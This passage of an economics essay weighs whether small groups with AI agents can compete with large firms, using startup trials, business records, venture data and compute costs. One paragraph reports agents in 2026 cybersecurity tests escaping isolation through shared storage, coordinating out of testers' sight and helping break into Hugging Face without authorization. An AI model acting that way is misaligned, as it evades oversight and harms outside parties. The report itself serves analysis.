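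But size in this model counts AI copies as well as people, so the giant firm could be five people and a million agents, if those people can pay for the computing power and find enough customers. A small firm that arrives late is at risk in the model because it would face a rival whose costs fall as it grows. But that rival needs a large market. In the example, human and mixed firms survive in a niche market, where demand runs out early, even when AI coordination exceeds 1. Imas and colleagues also say that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one firm from taking over.

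People also keep an advantage that tests of single workers miss. In the example, a coder and a writer each have a competence of 1.8 alone, because each is weak at the other's job and the weaker skill limits output (using a constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of one half). A team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so a mixed human team can beat an AI that is better than each of its members. A small group would therefore do better to choose people whose strengths differ from the model's.

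Imas and colleagues stress that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and they call the formula in their example somewhat ad hoc. The other models in this debate are just as conditional. They give thresholds, but no measurements of λ for a real café chain or y for a real company to show which side of a threshold it is on. The most useful evidence available is about how well AI agents work together now.

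### How well AI teams organize themselves

So far AI agents coordinate rather poorly. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which Cemri and colleagues found that teams of agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing over work or didn't check it. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents worsened performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70%. The models in those tests are now old, but the problem persists. In September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents working for a long time. The 64 agents on the Bun rewrite did well partly because the code was in separate files and a test suite could catch mistakes in how the pieces worked together.

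Agents can also coordinate on the wrong thing. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the testers would grade them, and 700 of the agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorized this. A group of five people could not have read the messages in time to notice.

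Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on what goes wrong in ordinary work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, they asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the models sacrificed. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a project manager agent split it among eight programmer agents, all running the same model.

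With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on that task, at 3 points. A group therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's capability or from how a team of the same model did on another task.

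The main cause on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and leaves the whole task to someone else. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task.

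Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety document with a safety lead, one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task it came close with every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap. All the models were Claude, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

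A safety lead and a written policy are ordinary management tools. AI teams seem to need internal organization much as human teams do, but a small group can supply these parts of it with a page of instructions and no extra staff. Knowing that something is wrong is harder, because a real business usually has no list of right answers like the one Srinivasan and colleagues had for their patients.

People in the group will also still have to make some decisions themselves, and their time is limited. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a manager who spends part of the day on each subordinate. AI removes the routine part of that time but leaves a minimum for decisions that are important, hard to reverse and too costly to try out first. If each subordinate takes 10% of the manager's time, the manager can handle 10 subordinates. If AI cuts this to a minimum of 2%, the manager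 can handle 50, and further improvements in AI don't raise that number unless the minimum falls.

Large companies seem to be getting flatter. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 public American firms, which cut layers of management after adopting AI. But Farach assumes, rather than measures, the minimum share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes, and says that applying the model to people who supervise AI agents would need a separate test. If the model does apply, and each agent takes 2% of a supervisor's time, five people could direct about 250 agents on work that needs their judgment, and far more on work that automatic tests can check.

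## Field experiments and business records: how far small companies get with AI

Five people may be able to direct hundreds of agents, but they still need customers for what the agents make. Startups are the easiest place to check how far such a group gets, because thousands of them use AI and leave records of their revenue, staff and investment. Some people expect very small companies to become extremely valuable. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI about a betting pool among technology executives on when a one-person company will first be worth a billion dollars. So far the records show many more small companies than before, and much larger gains for the best of them than for the typical one.

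### Two randomized trials

The business school INSEAD runs a three-month program for startups around the world. *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 paper by Kim, Kim and Koning, reports an experiment on 515 startups in the program. The researchers randomly assigned 255 to a treatment group and 260 to a control group, according to a summary by Buteau, *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. Every startup received about $25,000 in credits for AI models and other tools, plus three hours of technical training a week. The groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. Founders in the control group learned standard startup methods, such as how to describe their likely customers. Founders in the treatment group studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI, including one that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments.

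The treated startups found 44% more uses for AI and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group. They also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, but their demand for labor did not change. Buteau puts the drop at $220,000, which implies that the control startups wanted about $557,000 on average and the treated ones about $337,000.

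Both groups had the same AI, so the 1.9-fold difference in revenue reflects the value of knowing where to use it. This is fairly good news for outsider groups, since an hour of case studies a week is easy to manage. Buteau also reports an estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26%. The treated startups found 2.7 extra uses on average, and 1.26^2.7 is about 1.9, so the extra uses could account for the whole difference. The estimate assumes that the workshops helped in no other way, which is hard to confirm.

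The extra tasks were all internal, such as building the product, designing web pages and modeling finances. The startups did no more interviews with potential customers and no more pitches to investors than the control group. They still won more customers, perhaps because they had a better product to show. But the weak-links models would predict this pattern, in which AI speeds up founders' internal work and leaves their dealings with outsiders at about the same pace.

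The sums were small, and the trial lasted just ten weeks. Only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the start. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup with no technical staff that went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers during the trial. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the average depends heavily on a few dozen companies. The capital figure is what founders said they wanted, and a startup that wants less money in its tenth week may want much more in its third year.

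In an earlier trial in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 640 entrepreneurs an assistant that answered business questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other half a standard business guide. The assistant was built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the researchers could not rule out that the average effect on revenue and profit was zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equally large, the average would be a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to detect because small businesses' revenue and profit vary so much.

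Struggling and successful owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Struggling owners tended to pick generic suggestions such as discounts and advertising, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. Successful owners picked ideas that suited their business. One worked out how to keep the power on during blackouts, and another began selling gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

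The trials differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to better models. The Kenyan assistant only gave advice, while the INSEAD founders could have AI write code and run whole workflows. The Kenyan trial compared owners who had AI with owners who had a guidebook, while both groups in the INSEAD trial had AI. The INSEAD founders had also got into a selective program, so they may have resembled the stronger Kenyan owners. Advice from a newer model might keep a struggling owner from offering a bad discount, but it would take another trial to find out.

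### More startups, and smaller ones

Business registers cover millions of companies, compared with hundreds in trials. AI wasn't randomly assigned to industries, so economists compare industries that can use it a lot with those that can't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, begin with records of the work tasks that people bring to Claude. These give each occupation a score for its exposure to AI. An industry's exposure is then

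sum over occupations of (share of the industry's workers in the occupation × the occupation's score).

If 30% of an industry's workers are programmers with an exposure score of 0.5 and the rest are drivers with a score of 0, the industry's exposure is 0.15. Bena and colleagues compare industries above the median exposure with those below it. If the number of new firms rose by 32% in the more exposed industries and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect of AI would be a 20% increase (1.32/1.10 = 1.2).

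Industries more exposed to AI gained more startups in two data sources, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain. The estimated effect is just over 20% in a business directory that covers 2020 to 2024, but only 3.8% in the US Census Bureau's monthly counts of business applications. The Census data divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, which makes the comparison between industries less precise, and many applications never turn into a business.

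The extra startups were small. More firms started below the usual size for their industry, while the number starting above it did not change. In a separate database, where the average startup had 4.6 employees, the exposed startups began with nearly 25% fewer, or about one person.

Gupta and colleagues studied 94,789 American startups that already existed when ChatGPT came out. They measured each startup's exposure to AI from the jobs its staff held just before the release. A startup whose tasks were all exposed would have cut its staff by about 7.5%. The average startup had 11 employees and an exposure of 31%, so by this estimate it lost about a quarter of one job. If a founder had a computer science degree, the cut at full exposure was about 19%. Most startups in this period were still some way from replacing their staff with AI.

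Venture capital firms changed how they invest. Firms that had put their money into exposed industries and states made first investments that were 12% smaller after ChatGPT, and made 7 to 8% more of them. Multiplying 0.88 by 1.08 gives 0.95, so the total they invested hardly moved, and Gupta and colleagues cannot distinguish the change from zero. Meanwhile, existing startups with full exposure raised about 50% more money in total than they otherwise would have. AI seems to have made a first attempt cheaper without making growth cheap, at least for software and services. (A port or a data center has to raise money on a different scale.)

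### Other causes of the boom

At about the same time, industries were also recovering from the pandemic, remote work had spread, and higher interest rates had made investors more cautious. Gupta and colleagues compare startups in the same industry or state in the same quarter, which removes many of these influences. They still find the drop in employment when they leave out technology industries, California and New York, or every startup that had already raised venture capital, and when they account for how much of a startup's work can be done remotely. Bena and colleagues get slightly stronger results when they leave out 2020, and the same results when they let industries with different rates of closure during the pandemic follow separate trends.

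A more awkward problem is that their exposure measure uses Claude records from December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so an industry could score highly because it was already booming and many of its people used Claude. This is less of a worry because the industry ranking agrees fairly well with older measures based on job descriptions and expert judgment (correlations of 0.7 to 0.8).

Part of the boom also comes from people selling AI rather than using it to save on staff. Among the startups founded in 2023 or later that Bena and colleagues could classify, 42.8% offered a product that depends on generative AI. A new market for AI products helps founders who want to sell them, but it does little for a political movement or for someone who wants to run a port. These startups also depend on a few large suppliers. Only 1.3% of them build core models or infrastructure, and only 5.2%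 rely little on other companies' models. An interruption like the one in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its newest models, could therefore stop many of them from operating unless they had an open-weight model ready.

In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied China using a different measure of exposure to AI, local AI patents. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometers and compared cells with and without AI patents from 2010 to 2019. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents gained a total of about 51,000 extra new firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. Cells with other kinds of patents showed almost no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect inventive areas doing well.

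All of the increase in new firms in China came from firms with less than a million yuan in registered capital. Fewer large firms entered, and entry fell slightly in construction and manufacturing. This fits the idea that AI lowers the cost of starting a business when most of the work is intellectual, but helps little when the founder needs a factory.

### How solo are solo companies?

One-person businesses have grown especially fast. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili says that applications for businesses unlikely to hire anyone rose by 26.8% in AI-exposed sectors between early 2024 and early 2026, but stayed flat in other sectors. Before that, applications in the two groups had moved roughly together. Her interviewer, Steven Davis, points out that remote work also took off in the exposed sectors, and she agrees that her data can't establish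 AI as the main cause.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of business spending, finds that the firms most exposed to AI spent about three cents on it for each dollar of labor they replaced. This saving applies only to the work they chose to give to AI, which was presumably the easiest to replace.

Many one-person businesses still pay other people. *Not So Solo* (Bowen, 2026) used payment records from the payroll company Gusto and found that 43.5% of businesses without employees paid at least one contractor in 2025. Of those, 61% paid two or more. Gusto's customers probably hire more help than the average one-person business, so the national figure may be lower. Creative work was the most common kind of contract work, at 27.2%, and AI might well take it over. But in real estate 64% of the contractors were sales agents, and in health care 46% were clinicians. Owners hired them for relationships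 and qualifications as well as intellectual labor, so AI will probably be slower to replace them.

So the number of solo founders is a poor guide to how many people it takes to run a company, because it counts only owners. The contractor figures are mostly encouraging for a small group, because they show that much of the labor it lacks can be hired by the month. In Bowen's data, an owner and a contractor typically work together for five months.

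### Who gets to the top

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products and vote on them. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. The solo share rose most in categories that teams used to dominate, such as business software and financial technology.

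Across all products, the share made by teams fell by two percentage points after ChatGPT, but in the daily top ten it rose from 50% to 53%. It also rose in the top 30, from 38% to 40%, though that change could be due to chance. The gain in the top ten was largest for teams of five or more, while the shares of solo founders and pairs fell.

These shifts are modest, and the ranking is an imperfect measure of quality because it reflects votes and comments around the launch. Five founders know more people who might vote than one founder does. More importantly, a team of five is a small group in the sense used here, so the Product Hunt results are evidence against working alone but provide little evidence about whether anyone needs a large organization.

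Revenue is a better measure of success than votes. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports figures from Stripe Atlas, a service that sets up companies and connects them to Stripe's payment system. Solo founders started 63% of the standard American corporations formed there in the second quarter of 2026, up to the time of writing. In 2025, the median solo startup's revenue in its first six months was 23% lower than in 2024, while revenue for the top tenth was 19% higher.

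In 2025 the top decile earned 61 times as much as the median, up from about 34 times four years earlier. The two percentage changes imply a ratio of about 39 in 2024 (61 × 0.77/1.19), so most of the widening happened in a single year. Coding agents came into common use that year, though the timing alone doesn't prove they caused it.

Stripe found that solo startups brought in more revenue at first, but that by month 24 top-decile startups with several founders earned 53% more than top-decile solo ones, even after accounting for investor funding. Among startups without outside investors, the gap at the 99th percentile was only 5%. Stripe sells its service to solo founders, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the advantage of teams.

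### Why the typical founder earns less

The simplest explanation for the falling median is that more people now start companies without much commitment. Suppose 50 founders who earn nothing join 100 who earn something. The median drops to what the 75th-best founder earns, even though nobody's business has got worse. But the cutoff for the top decile also drops, from the 10th-best founder to the 15th-best. Casual entry can explain why the median fell in Stripe's data, but not why the top decile rose. That rise happened either because AI made strong founders more productive or because more strong founders decided to start companies without partners.

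Product Hunt gives only weak support for a change in commitment. The share of solo products with no update on the site within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. Kim and colleagues treat this as a substantial effect given the high starting point, but it also means that nearly all solo founders launched once and stopped there before ChatGPT too. What changed is mainly how many of them there are. (A founder can also keep improving a product without posting about it.)

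Competition from imitators could also lower the median. If one founder can build an app in a weekend, others can too, and more sellers then split the same customers. Teece described this problem for ideas that are easy to copy. The evidence is indirect. Combinations of tags on Product Hunt became more unusual after ChatGPT, about 4% more so for solo founders than for teams. That looks like the opposite of imitation, but the gain in variety gradually faded. Kim and colleagues suspect that similar tools lead people to similar ideas and that an early public launch invites copying, but they don't measure copying directly. Tags are also a crude guide, since two apps with different tags can do much the same thing.

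Finding and keeping customers seems to be the more important limit. In Stripe's data, nearly 30% of a top-decile solo founder's customers came back the following month, compared with 8% for a founder in the middle. The top founders sold into an average of ten countries in their first month, and the middle ones into three. This evidence is partly circular, because a company with more returning customers will almost by definition have more revenue. But the INSEAD trial, which was randomized, also suggests that customers are a limit, since its treated founders did more of everything except tasks involving customers and investors.

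The advantage of teams is harder to explain. A solo founder can start without getting anyone else's agreement, which may be why solo startups earn more early on. Later, sales, support and the product all need attention in the same week. A second founder adds hours for work that AI can't do, and perhaps different skills, as in Imas and colleagues' example of the coder and the writer. Teams could also do better because a promising idea makes it easier to attract a co-founder. Nobody assigned co-founders at random, so the Stripe data can't separate these explanations.

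Two founders who together earn 53% more than a solo founder each get about 23% less than the solo founder, so the 53% doesn't give someone who wants income a reason to take a partner. The total matters more to a group that wants large-scale outcomes, and a few founders with AI seem to reach a higher total than one founder does. Coordinating three or four people probably takes little effort.

### From customers to power

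Nearly all these records predate the current models. Cai and colleagues' data end in 2024, Bena and colleagues' in April 2025, and the Product Hunt launches in July 2025. Stripe's two-year comparison uses companies founded in 2022 and 2023, which spent their first months with models that could not reliably finish an hour of programming unaided. Founders in late 2026 can give AI much longer tasks. The figures on team size and staffing therefore probably overstate how many people a software company needs now. It is less clear that the records overstate the difficulty of finding customers, because every competitor has the new models too.

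Success in these data also requires very little from other people. A customer who pays for an app makes a small commitment and can cancel next month. A startup can double its revenue without changing what anyone is allowed to do, and a high rank on Product Hunt lasts for a day. Evidence of power would appear in different records. For example, a solo founder can launch a finance app on Product Hunt without a banking license, so the rising solo share in financial technology doesn't mean that more individuals are running banks.

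Stripe's revenue figures also exclude founders whom Stripe or its partner banks turned away. For founders who are accepted, Stripe says Atlas can provide a legal entity, a bank account and a way to accept payments within two business days. That makes legal standing look almost as easy to get as computing power, at least for an ordinary software company.

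## Investment and market data: access to money, computing power and physical assets

A software founder can register a company and open a bank account within days. A group that wants a port, a factory or a new drug must also persuade someone to provide a large sum of money, and a good plan may not be enough. Economists have a standard explanation for why investors turn down projects that would be profitable.

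### Why a good plan can go unfunded

Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 150 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the founders work hard, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and so returns 135 on average. If they shirk, the probability drops to 0.5, but they get a private benefit worth 20, such as time for another venture. Investors can see whether the project succeeds but not how hard the founders work.

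If the founders keep an amount S when they succeed, they get 0.9 × S on average by working hard and 0.5 × S + 20 by shirking. They will work hard only if S is at least 20/(0.9 − 0.5), or 50. That leaves 100 for investors, who get it nine times out of ten, so the founders can promise them at most 90 on average and need 10 of their own.

Founders with nothing of their own to invest would have to promise investors 111 on success to cover the full cost. That would leave the founders 39 on success, so they could expect to gain 35 if they work and about 39.4 if they shirk. They would therefore shirk, and investors who expect this won't invest.

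The example follows the model in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997), where all firms have equally good projects and differ only in how much money they start with. A better pitch therefore wouldn't help the firms with little money.

Lower costs would reduce the money founders need. If a project costs 100 and investors will provide up to 90, the founders need 10. AI has to save only 10 for investors to cover the whole cost. If it makes intellectual work 80% cheaper, such work has to be just 12.5% of the original cost, and plenty of physical projects probably spend that much on design, legal work and administration. If the cost is all physical, the founders still need 10. The size of the project matters too, since many founders could provide a tenth of the cost of a $1 million project, but a tenth of a $1 billion port is $100 million.

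AI also helps rivals. If competition cuts the payoff from 150 to 125, the founders can promise investors only 67.5 (0.9 × 75). A project that costs 70 then needs 2.5 from the founders again, even though it would still return 112.5 on average.

A bank or venture fund can reduce the problem by monitoring the founders. Suppose monitoring costs the fund 4 and cuts the founders' private benefit from 20 to 8. The founders now need only 8/0.4, or 20, to stay diligent, and the fund needs 4/0.4, or 10, to make monitoring worthwhile. This leaves 120 for other investors, worth 108 on average, so founders with no money can get funding. However, monitors in the model must also invest their own money, which limits how many projects they can monitor. AI could make it cheaper to read accounts and spot trouble, which might help outsiders more than better plans would.

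The model fits some of what happened in the credit crunches of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Holmstrom and Tirole point out that small firms with little collateral suffered most, while larger ones could renegotiate their loans or borrow directly from the market. Lenders may also have thought the small firms' projects were worse, so the pattern doesn't prove that hidden effort was the cause.

### Where the money goes in 2026

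Investors have more money for startups than ever, and most of it goes to a few companies. According to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a joint publication of a data company and the American venture capital association, rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of the $412.7 billion invested in American startups in the first half of 2026. AI companies took 86%, so at least 73.5% of the money went to AI companies in rounds of that size (87.5 + 86 − 100). NVCA (2026) put AI's share at 65.4% for all of 2025, and Dominguez (2026), in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3, AI Benchmarks Chase the Wrong Goals*, put it at 82.7% for the first three quarters of 2026.

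Anthropic's $65 billion round was larger than all rounds under $100 million put together, which came to $51.4 billion. ($15 billion of Anthropic's round was money that investors had committed earlier.)

Venture rounds under $100 million are bringing in more money than in 2024, even though their share of the total fell from 43.8% that year to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Their share fell because the total grew enormously. These smaller rounds raised about $94 billion in 2024 and $106 billion in 2025, and were on pace for about $103 billion in 2026. PitchBook-NVCA expect a record of more than 10,000 companies to raise their first venture round this year. So far, the giant rounds don't seem to have taken money away from small ones. A group that needs $3 million for software has roughly the same chance of raising it as before, but one that needs $3 billion is competing for money that goes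 almost entirely to companies investors already know.

Capital is also concentrated among the investors who monitor founders. In the first quarter of 2026, five venture firms raised 73.1% of all new commitments, according to PitchBook-NVCA. An outsider rejected by all five can still go to hundreds of smaller funds, but few of those could lead a very large round. All these figures leave out founders who asked for money and got none, so they can't show how many good plans went unfunded.

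The largest companies hardly need investors' permission to spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. By the end of September they had spent over $515 billion of it, about as much as venture investors put into all American startups over the same period.

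Most of this money comes from the companies' existing businesses. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September. It spent $42.4 billion more than that, mainly because its purchases of property and equipment, largely for AI, had risen by $94.8 billion. Few outsiders could run such a deficit for a month. An insider group at the top of such a company starts with far more than the founders' 10 in the example, and can begin a project without investors' approval.

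Borrowing to build is expensive for anyone without that kind of income. Dominguez reports that bonds from CoreWeave, which builds and rents out data centers, yield 15%, while the newsletter Newcomer calculates that the business needs rates closer to 6%. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is $90 million a year in interest.

### Renting a model instead of building one

Most small groups could never afford to train a leading AI model of their own. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. The highest cost has roughly doubled every year, somewhat slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found in 2024, when it projected runs of over a billion dollars by 2027. The estimates carry substantial uncertainty because developers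 publish little about their costs.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic spent a total of nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

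Renting a model costs far less than training one. The translation of Bun would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, so a training budget of $300 million would pay for about 1,800 projects of that size. Owning a model makes no sense for nearly every purpose a small group might have. Epoch AI says that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost. This may help explain why open-weight models are only about three months behind.

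Anthropic also rents much of its computing power. The commitments in its draft filing to go public include $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). In the November version, Anthropic expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion.

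Anthropic has several large suppliers and long contracts, so it can plan years ahead, and none of its suppliers would want to lose it. A group of five that pays by the token has no such contract, and losing it would hardly matter to its supplier. But the group is free to leave, since Anthropic warns that much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment.

### When a supplier says no

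A well-documented case is Windsurf, a company that sold an AI coding tool. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf bought some access to Claude through other companies, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and promoted a Google model instead.

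Windsurf survived Anthropic's cut to its access because its product could run on several models. The case also suggests that startups are at more risk of being cut off than groups such as tenants' associations. Anthropic has little reason to cut off a tenants' association, which doesn't compete with it, but a successful startup may come to compete with its supplier or join a company that does.

Political groups that depend on a hosting company also risk being cut off. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, citing posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month even though it had users and money.

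Suppliers can also raise prices, though competition limits how far. If a leading developer doubled its prices, customers who could manage with a model three months behind would switch to an open-weight one, which many companies host. A group can prepare by testing its work on a second model and keeping its data outside its main supplier's systems. This costs little and protects the group well against a dispute with one supplier, but much less against a general chip shortage, because open-weight models also need chips.

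### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, which its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed mainly to the higher cost of memory chips. He told investors that even at that level, Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet all of this year's demand (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

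Buyers with less money face the same shortage. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) cites estimates from the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the world's available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%. It also expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

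A small hardware company must compete for the remaining half with phone makers that order millions of chips at a time. A small group that only rents AI is better protected, since it needs little memory of its own and the shortage only somewhat raises the prices it pays. Large buyers get ahead of smaller ones by committing to purchases early. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, plus $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations.

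Money doesn't always buy computing capacity quickly. Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Data centers also need electricity, and PitchBook-NVCA warn that permitting delays, queues for grid connections and a lack of transmission lines threaten companies' timetables. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 took about five years to go from connection request to operation. AI can prepare a better connection request, but the grid operator still has to study it and someone may have to build a new line. A group also needs land with enough power nearby, and local votes against data centers are a growing obstacle.

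The memory shortage is probably temporary, because manufacturers can build more factories when prices are high. Building them takes years and billions of dollars, so the shortage may still outlast many startups. Sites with deep water next to a good road and railway are a more durable bottleneck, because few more can be created.

### Drug development

In drug development, AI can do much for a small group but also leaves much undone. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually takes specialized biology models. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

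At that rate, a group that tested 20 designs would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89^20), if its target were no harder than these and the results were independent. A contract laboratory can make and test the proteins, so five people without their own laboratory could probably get this far.

Binding to a target is only an early step. A drug must also reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough, do little harm and actually help patients. The usual way to find out is a series of trials in people. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, analyzed trials from 2011 to 2020 and found these averages:

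| Stage | Share that go on to the next stage | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly safety | 52.0% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2, first signs of benefit | 28.9% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3, large confirming trials | 57.8% | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 1.3 years |

Multiplying these success rates gives a drug entering phase 1 a 7.9% chance of approval, after about ten and a half years. Even if AI made drug design instant and free, that wait would remain.

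The costs are large mainly because of failed drugs. Moore and colleagues estimated that, for drugs approved in 2015 and 2016, the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on for approval, was about $19 million. A well-funded startup can raise that. But Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 that the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was around $1 billion, including failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years. These are the most widely used public estimates, and costs have probably risen since.

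Better designs could still lower the cost of each approved drug. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 28.9% to 50%, the overall chance of approval would rise to 13.6%, and developers would need about seven candidates per approved drug instead of nearly 13. This would save far more than making design cheaper. But AI would have to predict what helps patients, and success in a binding test is weak evidence that it can.

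Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, has gone further than most such companies. It took about 18 months to choose a drug candidate for a fatal lung disease, and in 2025 it published results from a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. It got those results more than three years after choosing the candidate, and a larger trial was still needed.

Small biotechnology companies usually hire contract research organizations to run the early trials, then license the drug to a large company, or sell themselves to one, before the expensive phase 3 trials. The founders can become rich, and patients get a drug that might not otherwise exist. But the large company decides how to run the later trials, which diseases to try next and what to charge. A group that wants money can accept this loss of control more easily than a group that wants power.

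### What a group can rent

Contract research is one way small groups can now operate without owning much. They can also hire factories and warehouses as easily as they rent AI models, and raise money from the public when investors refuse. This works well in some industries. Nvidia became the leading maker of AI chips without owning a chip factory, because TSMC of Taiwan manufactures its designs. Renting also moves risk to the owner, because a tenant can leave before the equipment is obsolete. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, as Fitzgerald notes.

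Existing assets of the kind Teece calls generic are the easiest to rent, because a group that one owner refuses can try another. Warehouse space, ordinary laboratory tests and AI models mostly qualify.

Renting is harder when the owner must first build the asset for the tenant. Meta has committed to pay 20%, or $8.2 billion, of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are supplying nearly $33 billion, presumably because they expect Meta to still be there to pay the rent. It would be unwise for them to build for five people with a good plan, even if the group wanted to own very little of the building. A small group that rents this way therefore faces the same financing problem as before, except that it must convince the owner instead of investors.

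Ownership also matters when a group can't tolerate an interruption. A startup can get through a week without hosting, but a city's water supplier can't shut down for that long. Ownership matters too when whoever controls the asset could become an opponent, as Parler found when Amazon stopped hosting it in 2021.

Crowdfunding lets companies raise money without traditional investors, but the sums are modest. American rules limit crowdfunded investment to $5 million a year per company, which is enough to develop a lot of software but not to run the median pivotal clinical trial. Donations and advance orders have no such limit, though few projects attract large amounts.

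Crypto finance can raise much more. Block.one raised about $4 billion, enough to pay for a large port, by selling digital tokens in 2017 and 2018, before its main product was available. It later paid $24 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that the sale was unregistered. The sale took place during a boom in which buyers hoped to resell their tokens at a profit, so it's a poor guide to what an ordinary project could raise.

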